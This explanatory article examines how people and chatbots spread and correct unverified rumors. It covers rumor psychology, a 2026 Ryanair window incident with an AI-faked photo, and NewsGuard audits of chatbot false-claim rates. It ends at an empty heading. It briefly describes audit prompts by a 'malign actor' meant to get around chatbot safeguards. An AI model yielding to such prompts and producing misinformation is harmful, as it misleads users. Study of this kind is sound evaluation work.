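# How language models absorb, repeat and correct unverified rumors

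## What counts as a rumor, and what can a language model do with one?

A rumor is an unverified claim about something that matters to the people who pass it on, and it may turn out to be true or false. Social scientists began to study rumors in earnest during the Second World War, and for most of the time since, they could assume that rumors travel from person to person. Now anyone can also ask a chat model, the kind of program behind services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, about a rumor that is still spreading, and get a fluent reply within seconds, whether or not anyone has established the facts.

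More than a billion people use AI chatbots, and a growing minority of them use chatbots to follow the news. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveys almost 100,000 people in 48 markets each year. In its 2026 survey, the share who use a chatbot for news every week rose from 7% to 10%, according to the University of Oxford. The technology site The Decoder reported that the figure is 17% among 18- to 24-year-olds. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) still describes this group as small. Only 1% of all respondents call chatbots their main source of news, so most of these users also get news elsewhere, and some will ask a chatbot whether a claim they have already seen is true.

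### Unverified is not the same as false

Robert Knapp, who analyzed more than a thousand wartime rumors from a Boston newspaper column, defined a rumor in 1944 as "a proposition for belief of topical reference disseminated without official verification". Three years later, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman defined rumors more broadly, as claims that spread without "secure standards of evidence", regardless of who vouches for them.

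Much of the later research uses a definition by the psychologists DiFonzo and Bordia. In *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (2007), they define rumors as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation". They say rumors arise in ambiguous or threatening situations and help people make sense of the situation or manage the risk. "Instrumentally relevant" means that people can act on the claim, as when someone hears that a dam is about to burst and leaves town.

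A claim counts as a rumor mainly because it is unverified, and that depends on the evidence behind the claim rather than its content. DiFonzo and Bordia give the example of a man who hears that a certain journal has published a special issue on rumors. If a colleague who has read the issue tells him, his evidence is secure. If his sixth-grade child heard it from classmates, he has almost no evidence, and the same true statement is a rumor.

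A rumor can be true. In the week after the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima, people there discussed several explanations of what had happened. One was that the Allies had sprayed the city with a fine mist of gasoline. Another, which was correct, was that the bomb drew its energy from splitting small particles. Both were rumors, because the people repeating them had no secure evidence for them.

True rumors are also common, at least around breaking news. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016) had journalists follow nine news events on Twitter and pick out posts that spread unverified claims. In the study's sample of 330 conversations, 159 concerned claims that proved true, 68 concerned claims that proved false, and 103 concerned claims that stayed unverified. Treating every rumor in the sample as false would therefore have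 been wrong more often than right where the claim was settled. These figures are not base rates for rumors in general, because the team chose widely shared posts and the 330 conversations covered only 140 separate stories.

The same study shows why "unverified" always needs a date attached. Among the rumors whose settling the team could time, the median true one took about two hours and the median false one more than fourteen. A claim that is still open the next morning therefore deserves more suspicion than it did when it was an hour old, even if no new evidence has come in. (This applies to claims that somebody eventually settles. Some never are.)

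Knapp's definition leaves it to officials to verify a claim, and officials can be wrong. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, as DiFonzo and Bordia recount, news media reported rumors of chaos, rape and killings in New Orleans as true because the mayor and the police chief had said so, and the stories later turned out to be unsubstantiated. By Knapp's definition, they would have stopped being rumors as soon as the mayor repeated them. The sociologist Gary Alan Fine (2007), in *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society*, traces the idea of "secured information" to wartime worries about control over official news, and argues that "rumor" is a label people with a stake in the matter apply to claims they find suspect. People don't use the label for claims they believe themselves; as Fine puts it, "We believe rumors that we label as 'facts'." A chatbot that tells millions of people which claims are established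 and which are hearsay now does some of this labeling.

### Misinformation, gossip and other relatives

Misinformation is false, whatever the intention of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads to deceive. To use either word, a speaker must know that the claim is wrong, and to use "disinformation" must also know something about the motive. Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird, who study online rumors at the University of Washington, faced this problem while tracking claims about the 2020 US election. In Issues in Science and Technology (2023), they report that the two terms often proved cumbersome or inaccurate, and that they returned to "rumor" in 2022 because it let them respond before anyone could judge truth or intent. They add that calling a claim misinformation when it may be valid, as happened with the theory that COVID-19 came from a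 laboratory, damages trust in whoever applied the label.

*Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues, 2017), a survey of software for tracking rumors, says that some recent work "misdefined" a rumor as false information. A program trained on data labeled that way learns to spot falsehoods but cannot mark a claim as unverified.

Gossip is talk that judges individuals, usually their private lives, and it helps people form and police their social circles. It may rest on good evidence. DiFonzo and Bordia allow for mixed cases, such as talk about the affair between President Clinton and Monica Lewinsky. Its subject made it gossip, but people were also passing on unverified claims about a matter of state. They treat the urban legend as a separate category, a complete story with a plot and a moral that turns up in many places with the local details changed.

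A conspiracy theory explains events as the secret plan of some group. It often spreads as a rumor. Spiro and Starbird, for example, mention theories of a coming sea floor collapse after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It differs from an ordinary rumor in how believers respond to evidence. A rumor about layoffs usually ends when the company publishes the list of names, but someone who believes in a plot can read the list as part of it.

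### How a chat model arrives at an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first and longest phase of training, software runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the word or piece that came next in the text. This trains the model to predict text, whether or not the text is true. The training data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the weights contain little or no information about later events.

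The developer then trains the model further on sample conversations and on judgments of which of several answers is better. This phase largely determines how readily a chat model hedges or refuses, and how far it goes along with a user who seems to have made up their mind. After release, the model's weights normally stay fixed, even as users ask it questions.

The model's input changes from one conversation to the next. It begins with instructions from the company that runs the service, which users usually do not see. The user's question follows, along with the earlier turns of the conversation and any picture or link the user has attached. Many services also use retrieval, in which software searches the web and adds text from the pages it finds to the input. The model then produces its answer one piece at a time, each piece depending on everything before it. The software usually picks among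 the likely pieces partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

A rumor can reach a model's answer through the model's weights, a retrieved page or the user's own question. Which route matters most depends on the rumor's age. Zubiaga and colleagues' survey separates long-standing rumors, such as the claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim, from those that emerge during breaking news. A model's training data will contain years of argument about the first kind but nothing about the second, so for breaking news the model depends on retrieved pages and the user's question.

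### The picture of the broken window

On July 10, 2026, a Ryanair flight left Thessaloniki in Greece for Memmingen in Germany. Minutes later a window broke, the cabin lost pressure and the plane turned back. Several claims about the incident circulated, and they turned out quite differently.

One was that the rush of air had pulled a passenger partly out of the window. An early story on the radio station Gaydio's site used the word "reportedly" and cited local Greek media and two industry sources who had spoken to Reuters. A day after the accident, Fortune (2026) stated the same thing without qualification. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, later took over the inquiry from the Greek authorities. According to its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), a flight attendant saw the man in seat 11F "partially lodged" in the damaged window while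 other passengers worked to pull him back. This supports most of the first-day story, but in September Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, insisted that no part of the man's body had got outside, as quoted in ABC News' *Ryanair CEO disputes report that injured passenger was partly sucked out window* (2026).

Greek media had also correctly reported that a piece of the engine smashed the window. The NTSB found that a fan blade had broken and that fragments had struck the fuselage. O'Leary spoke early on of "foreign object damage". The investigators have found signs of metal fatigue in the blade and bird remains in the engine, but have not yet said why the blade broke.

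A picture that appeared to show the wrecked window from inside the cabin also spread widely on social media. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* reports that it was made with AI. The file carried an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools, and the scene did not match genuine photographs, which show neither a destroyed window frame nor glass all over the seats. Irish fact-checkers reached the same conclusion on July 29. EDMO Ireland's *Weekly factchecking round-up* (2026) likens the picture's distortion of the story to a game of telephone.

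Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, was at the time running a trial in which it asked five chat models neutrally worded questions shortly before publishing each fact check. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said the Ryanair picture was real. When Full Fact asked again after publishing its article, all three answered correctly.

The stages above can explain both answers. The accident was too recent to be in the weights. A search in the first days would have found many true reports of a broken Ryanair window and perhaps no page about the picture. Once the fact check was online, a search could find it, and the answer changed without new training. OpenAI objected that Full Fact's questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. If so, a model may never have examined the picture and may have judged it by the story around it, which was true. Google objected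 that the trial used outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers. The case shows how a model can misjudge a fake picture when the story around it is true, but it is little evidence of how often chatbots err.

### Five possible answers

A model can respond to a rumor in five ways, which it can also combine. The example responses below are invented, and all concern the claim about the passenger.

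| Kind of answer | How it might sound |
|---|---|
| Assert | "A passenger was pulled partly out of the window." |
| Repeat with a hedge | "Greek media report that a passenger was pulled partly out." |
| Say it is unconfirmed | "Nobody has yet confirmed what happened to the passenger." |
| Debunk | "That is false, and here is the evidence." |
| Decline | "I can't help with claims about this accident." |

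None of these is always the safe choice. Asserting on the first day that an engine part had broken the window would have been premature, even though it was true. After the preliminary report, asserting it is correct. The hedged version suited the passenger's story on July 10, mainly because it showed who was reporting it. Hedging about the picture after the fact checks would have done harm, because "A photo reportedly shows the damage" keeps a known fake in circulation.

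The cause of the blade failure is still unconfirmed, but it would have been wrong to call the broken window unconfirmed, because passengers had filmed it. The picture was fake and the accident was real, so a model that debunked the picture and then called the accident fake too would have replaced one falsehood with another. O'Leary's denial in September would not have justified calling the passenger's story false either, because a flight attendant's account supported the passenger.

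Declining to answer is sometimes the cautious option. A model that cannot open an image has good reason to say so and stop. A model also has good reason not to name a suspect in a crime that is hours old. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, amateur investigators online identified people who turned out to be innocent. But a refusal at the end of July, when a search would have found two fact checks, would have left the user with only the picture.

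Answers about rumors are therefore hard to grade. A grader who judges them months later by what turned out to be true will reward a lucky guess and penalize a careful "not yet confirmed". A fair grade depends on what a search could have found when the user asked.

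## Why do people believe rumors and pass them on?

In the first hours after an event, people discuss it even though they know little about it and a search finds little. In the spring of 1954, residents of Bellingham, Washington, noticed small pits in their windshields. Some blamed teenagers with BB guns, and others suggested sand fleas or cosmic rays. Then a more frightening theory spread, that fallout from American hydrogen bomb tests had caused the damage. Within a week, people around Seattle, 90 miles away, were finding pits too. Spiro and Starbird recount in *Issues in Science and Technology* that car owners were seeing dings they had previously overlooked, and that the rumors faded soon after scientists and local authorities refuted the leading theories.

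People in Bellingham cared about the damage, could not explain it, worried about what it meant and heard their neighbors say the same. Researchers have proposed each of these four factors as a cause of rumor but disagree about how much each matters. Some of the best-known claims rest on very small studies.

### The basic law of rumor

The most famous explanation comes from Allport and Postman. In a 1945 paper, which Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, they argued that rumors on a subject circulate within a group in proportion to the subject's importance and ambiguity in the members' lives. They later called this the basic law of rumor and wrote it as a product:

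amount of rumor ≈ importance × ambiguity

The sign here means "varies with". *A Model to Measure the Spread Power of Rumors* (2020) explains that the two factors multiply because there is no rumor if either one is zero. The invented scores below rate importance and ambiguity from 0 to 5 for a rumor among employees that their office may close.

| Situation | Importance | Ambiguity | Product | Sum |
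|---|---|---|---|---|
| The staff hear of a possible closure and management stays silent | 5 | 4 | 20 | 9 |
| Management publishes the full list of closures | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| People with no connection to the company hear the same talk | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If importance and ambiguity were added rather than multiplied, the staff would go on trading rumors about closures after reading the complete list. Multiplying them also implies that clear information helps most where people care most. Removing one point of ambiguity lowers the product by five when importance is 5, but only by one when importance is 1. It would lower a sum by the same amount in both cases, so researchers could distinguish the two formulas by varying both factors.

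Allport and Postman's formula multiplies an event's importance by its ambiguity. They adapted it from Douglas McGregor's 1938 work on how people predict social events, rather than deriving it from data on rumors. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in the encyclopedia article *Rumor*, wrote that nobody had ever demonstrated the exact relationship, though he thought the formula named the right variables. Ratings of importance have no natural zero, so the product depends on where the scale starts. On scales from 1 to 10, an event with importance 8 and ambiguity 2 scores 16, and one with importance 5 and ambiguity 3 scores 15. If the same scales start at 0 instead, the scores become 7 and 8, and the order reverses.

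The evidence for the separate factors is better, at least for importance. Shibutani describes a rumor in a housing project that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Leon Festinger and his colleagues found that 62% of residents with children aged one to five had heard it, against 28% of the others. Parents of small children probably also talked more to one another, which would produce the same gap. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumor in a girls' school where the principal had abruptly removed four students from class. The rumor tied the removal to some missing examinations, and it spread far more when the issue was important than when it was relatively unimportant.

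However, *Consumer Rumors and Corporate Communications*, a review by Steele, Smith and McBroom (1999), mentions studies in which people were more willing to spread rumors they considered unimportant. The reviewers attribute this to the risk of angering others by passing on a serious claim that turns out to be false. If they are right, importance makes people both more interested in a rumor and more careful with it.

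Allport and Postman thought ambiguity could come from a lack of news, from conflicting reports or from distrust of whoever supplies the news. They had some evidence about distrust from the rumors after the attack on Pearl Harbor that Washington was hiding the extent of the losses. On February 20, 1942, they asked about 200 college students about this, and 68% thought the losses were greater than the official report had stated. President Roosevelt denied the rumors in a broadcast three days later. On February 25, in a comparable group, about two thirds of the students who had missed the speech believed the rumors, compared with roughly 44% of those who knew of it. Students chose whether to listen, so the speech may have had less effect than this gap suggests. Many who knew what the president had said did not accept it, and for them the matter presumably stayed ambiguous.

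*How Idle is Idle Talk?* (Donovan, 2007) argues that people often create the ambiguity themselves. In 1969 a rumor spread that Paul McCartney of the Beatles had died in a car accident three years earlier and been replaced by a double. News about McCartney was plentiful, and debunking only strengthened the rumor's claim of a cover-up. In online groups where parents exchanged stories of children kidnapped from shopping malls, Donovan found believers insisting that nobody could know how often it happened. In such cases, belief produces the ambiguity that the basic law treats as a cause of rumors.

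In 1953 the psychologist A. Chorus added a third variable, the critical sense of the people who hear the rumor. Later writers disagree on how it enters the formula. *Eight-Element Communication Model for Internet Health Rumors* multiplies by it, which read literally would mean that a more critical public spreads more rumors. Other accounts divide by it, so an importance of 5 and an ambiguity of 4 would give 20 with a critical sense of 1, and 10 with a critical sense of 2. Division better fits the idea that critical sense limits rumors, but the result grows without limit as critical sense approaches zero, so the formula is only a rough picture. According to Donovan, Chorus also noted that critical listeners do not necessarily stop a rumor, and may make it more accurate by checking it as it passes.

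### Rosnow's four variables

In 1991 the psychologist Ralph Rosnow dropped the formula and proposed that rumors arise and spread through an "optimal combination" of four things. *General uncertainty*, which replaces ambiguity, is the doubt people feel when events are unstable or hard to read. *Outcome-relevant involvement*, which replaces importance, is how much the outcome affects the person. He added *personal anxiety*, or worry about what may happen, and *credulity*, which here means how far someone believes the rumor. All four would apply to a Seattle driver in 1954 who didn't know what caused the pits, owned a pitted car, feared fallout and found the fallout theory believable.

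Steele and colleagues summarize Rosnow's view that anxiety affects whether people consider a rumor's truth before repeating it. Very anxious people pass a rumor on whether or not it seems true, and people with little anxiety don't bother to examine it. Only moderately anxious people weigh whether it is true and whether they might look foolish. Belief also matters more when the possible consequences are serious. People hesitate mainly over rumors that they doubt and that could do real damage, which may be why gossip spreads easily even when nobody believes it.

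This theory is more realistic than a product of two numbers, but it is harder to refute. With four variables and an unspecified optimum, it can fit a great many results, so studies that test a specific prediction are important. Most of these studies have been about anxiety.

### Hostility, fear and hope

Rumor researchers considered emotion from the start. Knapp sorted wartime rumors by the feeling they seemed to express: hostility toward some group ("wedge-drivers"), fear ("bogies") or a wish ("pipe dreams"). In a collection of 1,000 rumors from 1942, 66% were hostile, 25% were fearful and 2% were wishful, while the other 7% fit none of these categories. The hostile ones included stories that the Army wasted whole sides of beef and that the Russians greased their guns with American butter. One fearful rumor began after a coal ship sank by accident near the Cape Cod Canal. In the rumor, the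 enemy had torpedoed an American ship carrying thousands of nurses.

Allport and Postman thought rumors both explained and relieved emotional tension. A rumor that the Army wasted meat gave people who were short of it someone to blame, and complaining about the Army brought some relief. Someone with a son in combat could turn vague dread into a definite story and feel less alone after telling it.

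Knapp's percentages describe one country in one year. Allport and Postman report that as victory approached, the rumors were almost all about the end of the fighting. Donovan cites a study of the Nigerian civil war of 1967–70 in which pipe dreams dominated and wedge-drivers were fairly rare. Knapp also got his rumors largely from newspaper and magazine readers, who may have been more likely to report the nasty ones.

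### Anxious people and frightening rumors

Trait anxiety is a person's general tendency to be anxious. Situational anxiety comes from current circumstances, such as an exam or a gunman at large. Rumor anxiety is caused by a particular rumor and can affect someone who was calm before hearing it. Findings about one kind of anxiety do not necessarily apply to the others.

In *Anxiety and Rumor*, Anthony (1973) used a standard questionnaire, the Taylor Manifest Anxiety Scale, to classify four groups of eight people as high or low in trait anxiety. She then gave each group a rumor on a topic relevant to it, through a member she had chosen based on the group's social ties. The rumor spread more widely in the high-anxiety groups. Members of all the groups later rated their topics about equally important, which makes it less likely that importance explains the difference. But because each rumor spread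 within a group, the study compares only four group outcomes. Anthony also could not assign people to be anxious, so the difference might arise because anxious people talk more about everything.

In *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, Walker and Beckerle (1987) varied the situational anxiety of 24 college students who were waiting to retake an exam orally. Half of them watched a classmate fail it, and the other half reviewed easy sample questions. The more anxious students repeated rumors more eagerly. They repeated rumors that would increase anxiety just as often as rumors that would reduce it, which fits poorly with the idea that people pass on rumors to calm themselves down. Sharing a frightening story may still bring relief, as Allport and Postman supposed, but if so, the relief comes from telling the story and depends little on its content.

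Pezzo and Beckstead (2006), in *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, studied rumor anxiety in two real emergencies, the sudden death of a college student from meningitis and the sniper shootings around Washington, D.C. They concentrated on differences between the rumors that the same person had heard, whereas earlier studies had mostly compared people with one another. For example, if a student has heard both that the disease spread at a party and that the college is hiding a second case, a talkative temperament cannot explain why the student passes on one rumor and not the other.

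In both studies, people were much more likely to pass on a rumor if they believed it. How frightening the rumor was typically made no difference overall. Belief mattered most for the rumors that caused the most anxiety, although Rosnow had expected very anxious people to stop caring whether a rumor was true. Part of the conflict may arise because Rosnow was referring to a person's general level of anxiety rather than the anxiety caused by a particular rumor. The sniper study did find an effect of situational anxiety, in addition to the anxiety that individual rumors provoked.

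People do not have to believe a rumor to pass it on, though. In *The roles of personal relevance, anxiety, and source medium*, Weeks (2010) tested 90 students on two prominent rumors from the news. Personal relevance was the only significant predictor of whether they intended to pass a rumor on, and some were willing to pass on rumors they did not believe. The study measured what students said they would do, which may overstate what they would actually do. The parents Donovan describes suggest one possible motive. When challenged on the facts of a kidnapping story, they replied that the warning was worth spreading even if the event had never happened, because they thought a false alarm would do little harm and staying silent was dangerous.

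The effect of belief looks like the firmest of these results, because Pezzo and Beckstead found it in two studies of real emergencies, with each person serving as their own comparison. The evidence that anxious people spread rumors is weaker than you would expect from how often the idea is repeated, though the idea may well be right.

### What retelling does to a story

Allport and Postman also studied what happens to a rumor's content as it spreads. They projected a detailed picture onto a screen in front of an audience. Someone who could see it described about twenty details to a volunteer who could not. That volunteer repeated the description to the next, who had been waiting outside, and so on through six or seven people. They ran the experiment with more than forty groups, including students, soldiers, hospital patients, police officers and schoolchildren.

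The descriptions shrank quickly, a process Allport and Postman called *leveling*. In the 11 experiments for which they plotted the loss, about 70% of the details were gone after five or six retellings. Most of the loss came at the start. After that, the story was short enough to memorize, and the last two versions in a chain resembled each other more than any earlier pair.

In *sharpening*, the details that survive retelling become more prominent. In one chain, the sentence "there is a boy stealing and a man remonstrating with him" survived every retelling intact, apparently because "remonstrating" is an odd word. Sharpening can also exaggerate details. In retellings, a large figure in one picture became four figures, and a cigar that a man held firmly in his teeth was described as falling.

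In the third change, *assimilation*, tellers bend a story toward what they already expect or care about. Police officers who retold a scene with a policeman in it made him the center of the story and told it in his favor. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with this picture, the Black man held the razor in the final version. Allport and Postman said that hatred could produce this change, but so could a familiar stereotype in someone who bore no ill will.

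From this they concluded that a rumor is "never under any circumstances a valid guide for belief or conduct". That is hard to reconcile with the Twitter rumors that Zubiaga and colleagues studied, where claims that proved true outnumbered those that proved false by more than two to one. Donovan asks how correct information survives in rumors that turn out to be true if distortion is inevitable.

Much of the answer lies in the design of Allport and Postman's experiment, in which each volunteer heard the story once, from one person, and could not ask questions. They acknowledged this and four other differences from ordinary life. They argued that the other four, such as the instruction to be accurate and the very short delay before retelling, should have made the laboratory versions more accurate than real rumors. But the ban on questions made them less accurate, and this effect may outweigh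 the others. Shibutani cites Theodore Caplow's study of American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War, where many rumors grew more accurate as they spread. The soldiers checked what they heard, dropped details that officials denied and stopped listening to men who had been wrong before. Schachter and Burdick expected the rumor they planted in the girls' school to become distorted, but found no distortion.

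Natural rumors do not always get shorter. Warren Peterson and Noel Gist studied local talk about the murder of a 15-year-old girl and found a growing collection of details about the main suspect, including his marriage and his absence from a party at the time of the crime. Shibutani suggests that findings of shortening and growth can both be right, since each item may become more concise while people add new ones.

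### Working it out together

Volunteers who pass a rumor along a chain don't discuss it, though discussion is much of what people do with a rumor. Shibutani described rumor as group problem solving, in which people who lack reliable news pool what they know and settle on the most plausible account.

Bordia and DiFonzo (2004), in *Problem Solving in Social Interactions on the Internet*, followed 14 rumors through online discussion groups and classified each statement by what it contributed. The largest category, at 29% of statements, was sense-making, or trying to work out what was going on. Participants proposed explanations, criticized them, presented evidence and suggested ways to get more. Typically, someone introduced the rumor, others offered information and argued about it, and the group then reached a conclusion or lost interest.

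Twenty-nine percent is well short of a majority, but the researchers counted asking questions and supplying information separately, and these also help a group work something out. The sample favors rumors that people discuss, because the researchers generally looked for exchanges with at least five statements over at least two days. A rumor that someone forwards without comment would leave no such record. Still, the finding fits Caplow's soldiers much better than it fits volunteers reciting in turn what they have just heard.

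Groups can also reason their way to a false answer. German soldiers who invaded Belgium in 1914 had expected no resistance, and the Belgian Army's guerrilla tactics shocked them. They remembered the French irregular fighters of 1870 and assumed they were facing the same kind of attack. Soon rumors spread among them that priests were inciting civilians to murder and that church towers hid machine guns. *Misleading Ourselves* (2024) describes how rumors connect scattered data into a story of cause and effect. If everyone in the group starts from the same wrong assumption, more discussion makes the story more coherent but no more accurate.

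Shibutani thought people's level of excitement determined how they treated rumors. In a mild disruption, people use familiar channels and evaluate reports critically, and their conclusions are reasonably accurate. In a catastrophe, new channels form among strangers, and people act on reports they would normally question. When people are bored, they pass rumors on for fun, often without believing them. This would explain why the field studies disagree, but Shibutani drew the pattern from a large collection of case histories, in which nobody varied excitement while holding other factors constant.

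### Hearing it again

People also come to believe things because they have heard them before. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely trivia statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Students gave higher ratings to the statements that were repeated in each session, whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

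*The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis of 51 studies, found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement would be rated truer than about 69% of new statements, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. When people rated the same statement twice, the increase was slightly smaller, around 0.4 standard deviations.

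That is a moderate effect, given that repetition in these experiments adds no evidence. Most of them used trivia, about which people have no strong opinion and nothing to lose, so the effect may not be the same size for a rumor about one's employer. However, the political scientist Adam Berinsky has found that repetition also strengthens political rumors. Outside the laboratory, repetition can be reasonable evidence when it comes from several people who each saw the event. It is much weaker evidence when they all read the same post, and a listener often can't tell which has happened. Steele and colleagues note that people may also reject a claim from an unreliable source and accept it later, once they have forgotten where it came from.

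Repeating a rumor can make people believe it without making them more likely to pass it on. Spiro and Starbird's framework for predicting which rumors will go viral includes novelty as well as familiarity, because a claim that everyone has heard is no longer news. An old rumor can therefore be widely believed but seldom mentioned until a new event gives people a reason to bring it up.

### What carries over to a model

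Anxiety and involvement describe someone who stands to gain or lose. A language model has no such stake, so neither variable applies to it in Rosnow's sense, but its users' stakes affect it indirectly. People write most about what matters to them, so a rumor that frightened many people leaves many pages for a model to train on or retrieve. They also ask about what worries them, sometimes in wording that already assumes the worst.

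Ambiguity has a closer counterpart in language models. When the pages in a model's input conflict, or when there are hardly any, the model has evidence as poor as that of a person in a confusing situation. But it still returns probabilities for the next word. It feels no discomfort that would prompt it to look for more evidence, and it searches further or expresses doubt only if its training or the surrounding software leads it to.

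Repetition also affects language models, but through a different mechanism. Training raises the probability of text that appears often, so a false claim repeated on thousands of pages may become a likely continuation without any feeling of familiarity. The figure of half a standard deviation comes from human ratings and cannot predict the size of the effect in a model. A model's credulity would be how readily its answer adopts a claim from a web page or the user's question, and developers can change that through training.

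People and chatbots seem to differ in how they pass rumors on. A person who doubts a serious claim can keep quiet, and may do so for fear of embarrassment. A chatbot normally replies to every question, so doubt can only affect what the reply contains. When one model summarizes a page and another summarizes that summary without being able to question the first, the process is more like Allport and Postman's row of volunteers than soldiers checking a story with one another.

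## How often do chatbots repeat false rumors?

Published estimates range from about 7% to about 40% of answers. They come from audits, in which researchers write questions, put them to several chatbots and grade the replies. None of the estimates is based on a sample of the questions people really ask. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the auditors asked and what they counted as a failure.

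### NewsGuard's series

The longest-running audit is by NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news websites. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts take ten claims for each edition from the company's catalog of provably false claims and put each one to every chatbot in three ways. The "innocent user" asks about the claim neutrally. The "leading prompt" assumes the claim is true and asks for more details. The "malign actor" tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get around its safeguards. If the claim were that a mayor had resigned, the three prompts might be "Has the mayor resigned?", "Why did the mayor resign?" and "Write a news story about the mayor's resignation."

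Each chatbot gives 30 answers. An analyst marks an answer as a debunk if it refutes the claim, and as a non-response if the chatbot declines or says it lacks the context to judge. Any answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation, even if the chatbot also urges caution.

The table shows ten editions. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of answers that were false, excluding non-responses.

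| Edition | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Debunk | False share of remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
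| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| January 2026 | over 28% | – | – | – |

The best-known result from this series is in the title of NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which compares 18% in August 2024 with 35% in August 2025. Both figures are right, but the August 2024 rate is one of the two lowest in the series. NewsGuard had counted 90 false answers out of 300 in the first edition, a month earlier, so the rate rose only from 30% to 35% between July 2024 and August 2025. The rate stayed at 18% in *September 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), then climbed through the October and November editions to a peak of 40% in *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). The latest public figure is in *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again that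 spring, but the public summary of *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) gives no overall rate.

The fall in non-responses is much clearer, from 31% of answers in NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) to none a year later. NewsGuard attributes both this fall and the rise in false answers to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages. Debunks rose from 51% to 65% over the same year, so users were more likely to get a correct answer in 2025, but also more likely to get a false one.

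Whether that is progress depends on how bad a non-response is. NewsGuard describes a chatbot that declines to answer as an incomplete product, and its "fail rate" adds non-responses to false answers. By that measure the chatbots improved, from 49% to 35%. NewsGuard (2025) nevertheless wrote in the subtitle of its press release that the "average fail rate doubles", and explained the other calculation further down. For someone worried about a rumor, a refusal usually does less harm than a confident falsehood, so it seems better to report the two separately.

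The chatbots differed greatly. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that in August 2025, Inflection's Pi gave false information in 57% of its answers and Perplexity in 47%. The Decoder put Claude at 10% and Gemini at about 17%, and noted that Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier. NewsGuard told Axios that none of the ten companies had replied to its requests for comment.

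### A cargo plane over Iran

One claim from the June 2025 edition illustrates how chatbots can fail. During the war between Israel and Iran, social media posts with a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 claimed that a Chinese cargo plane had switched off its transponder and secretly flown to Iran. Talbot and Olson (2025) report in *AI False Claims Monitor* that NewsGuard checked the flight numbers and found that none of the planes had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace. Flightradar24 confirmed this by email, and the airline, Cargolux, denied the story on its website.

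NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether Flightradar24's data showed that China had sent planes with military aid, six days after that claim appeared. The question was neutral, but six of the chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

But the British newspaper The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had both published the story, and NewsGuard rates both as reliable. A careful person with a search engine might have made the same mistake. NewsGuard got its best evidence by writing to Flightradar24, which a chatbot answering a question could not do. A chatbot could have attributed the story to the two outlets and added that the airline denied it, if the denial was online by then.

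### Ten claims are a small sample

If the 300 answers in an edition were independent and the true rate were 30%, the standard error would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 300), or about 2.6 percentage points. The 95% margin of error would be about 5 points either way.

The answers are not independent, because most chatbots repeat some claims and almost none repeat others. Suppose the shares of answers that repeat each of the ten claims are 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 10, 10, 10 and 0 percent. These invented figures average 30%, like a typical edition, and have a standard deviation of 24 points. The standard error of the average is then 24 / √10, or 7.6 points. Multiplying it by 2.26, the standard multiplier for ten observations, gives a margin of 17 points either way, so the true rate behind the audit's 30% could be anywhere from 13% to 47%.

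Testing a hundred chatbots instead of ten would barely reduce the margin of error, because they would all get the same ten claims. NewsGuard would need about 90 claims to bring the margin down to 5 points. Comparisons between two editions are even less certain, because each edition uses its own ten claims. In this example, the margin for the comparison would be about 23 points, which is larger than the 17-point rise from 18% to 35%.

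Real claims may vary more or less within an edition than those in the example, but the published series fits the example well. The nine editions with complete figures average 27%, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. In the example, the choice of claims alone would produce nearly that much variation, even if the chatbots never changed. The chatbots did change, and they may have become worse, but the series can't show whether they did.

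Comparisons between chatbots in the same edition are fairer because each chatbot is tested on the same claims, but they are still based on 30 answers per chatbot. Gemini's rise from 7% to 17% amounts to three more false answers.

### What NewsGuard sells

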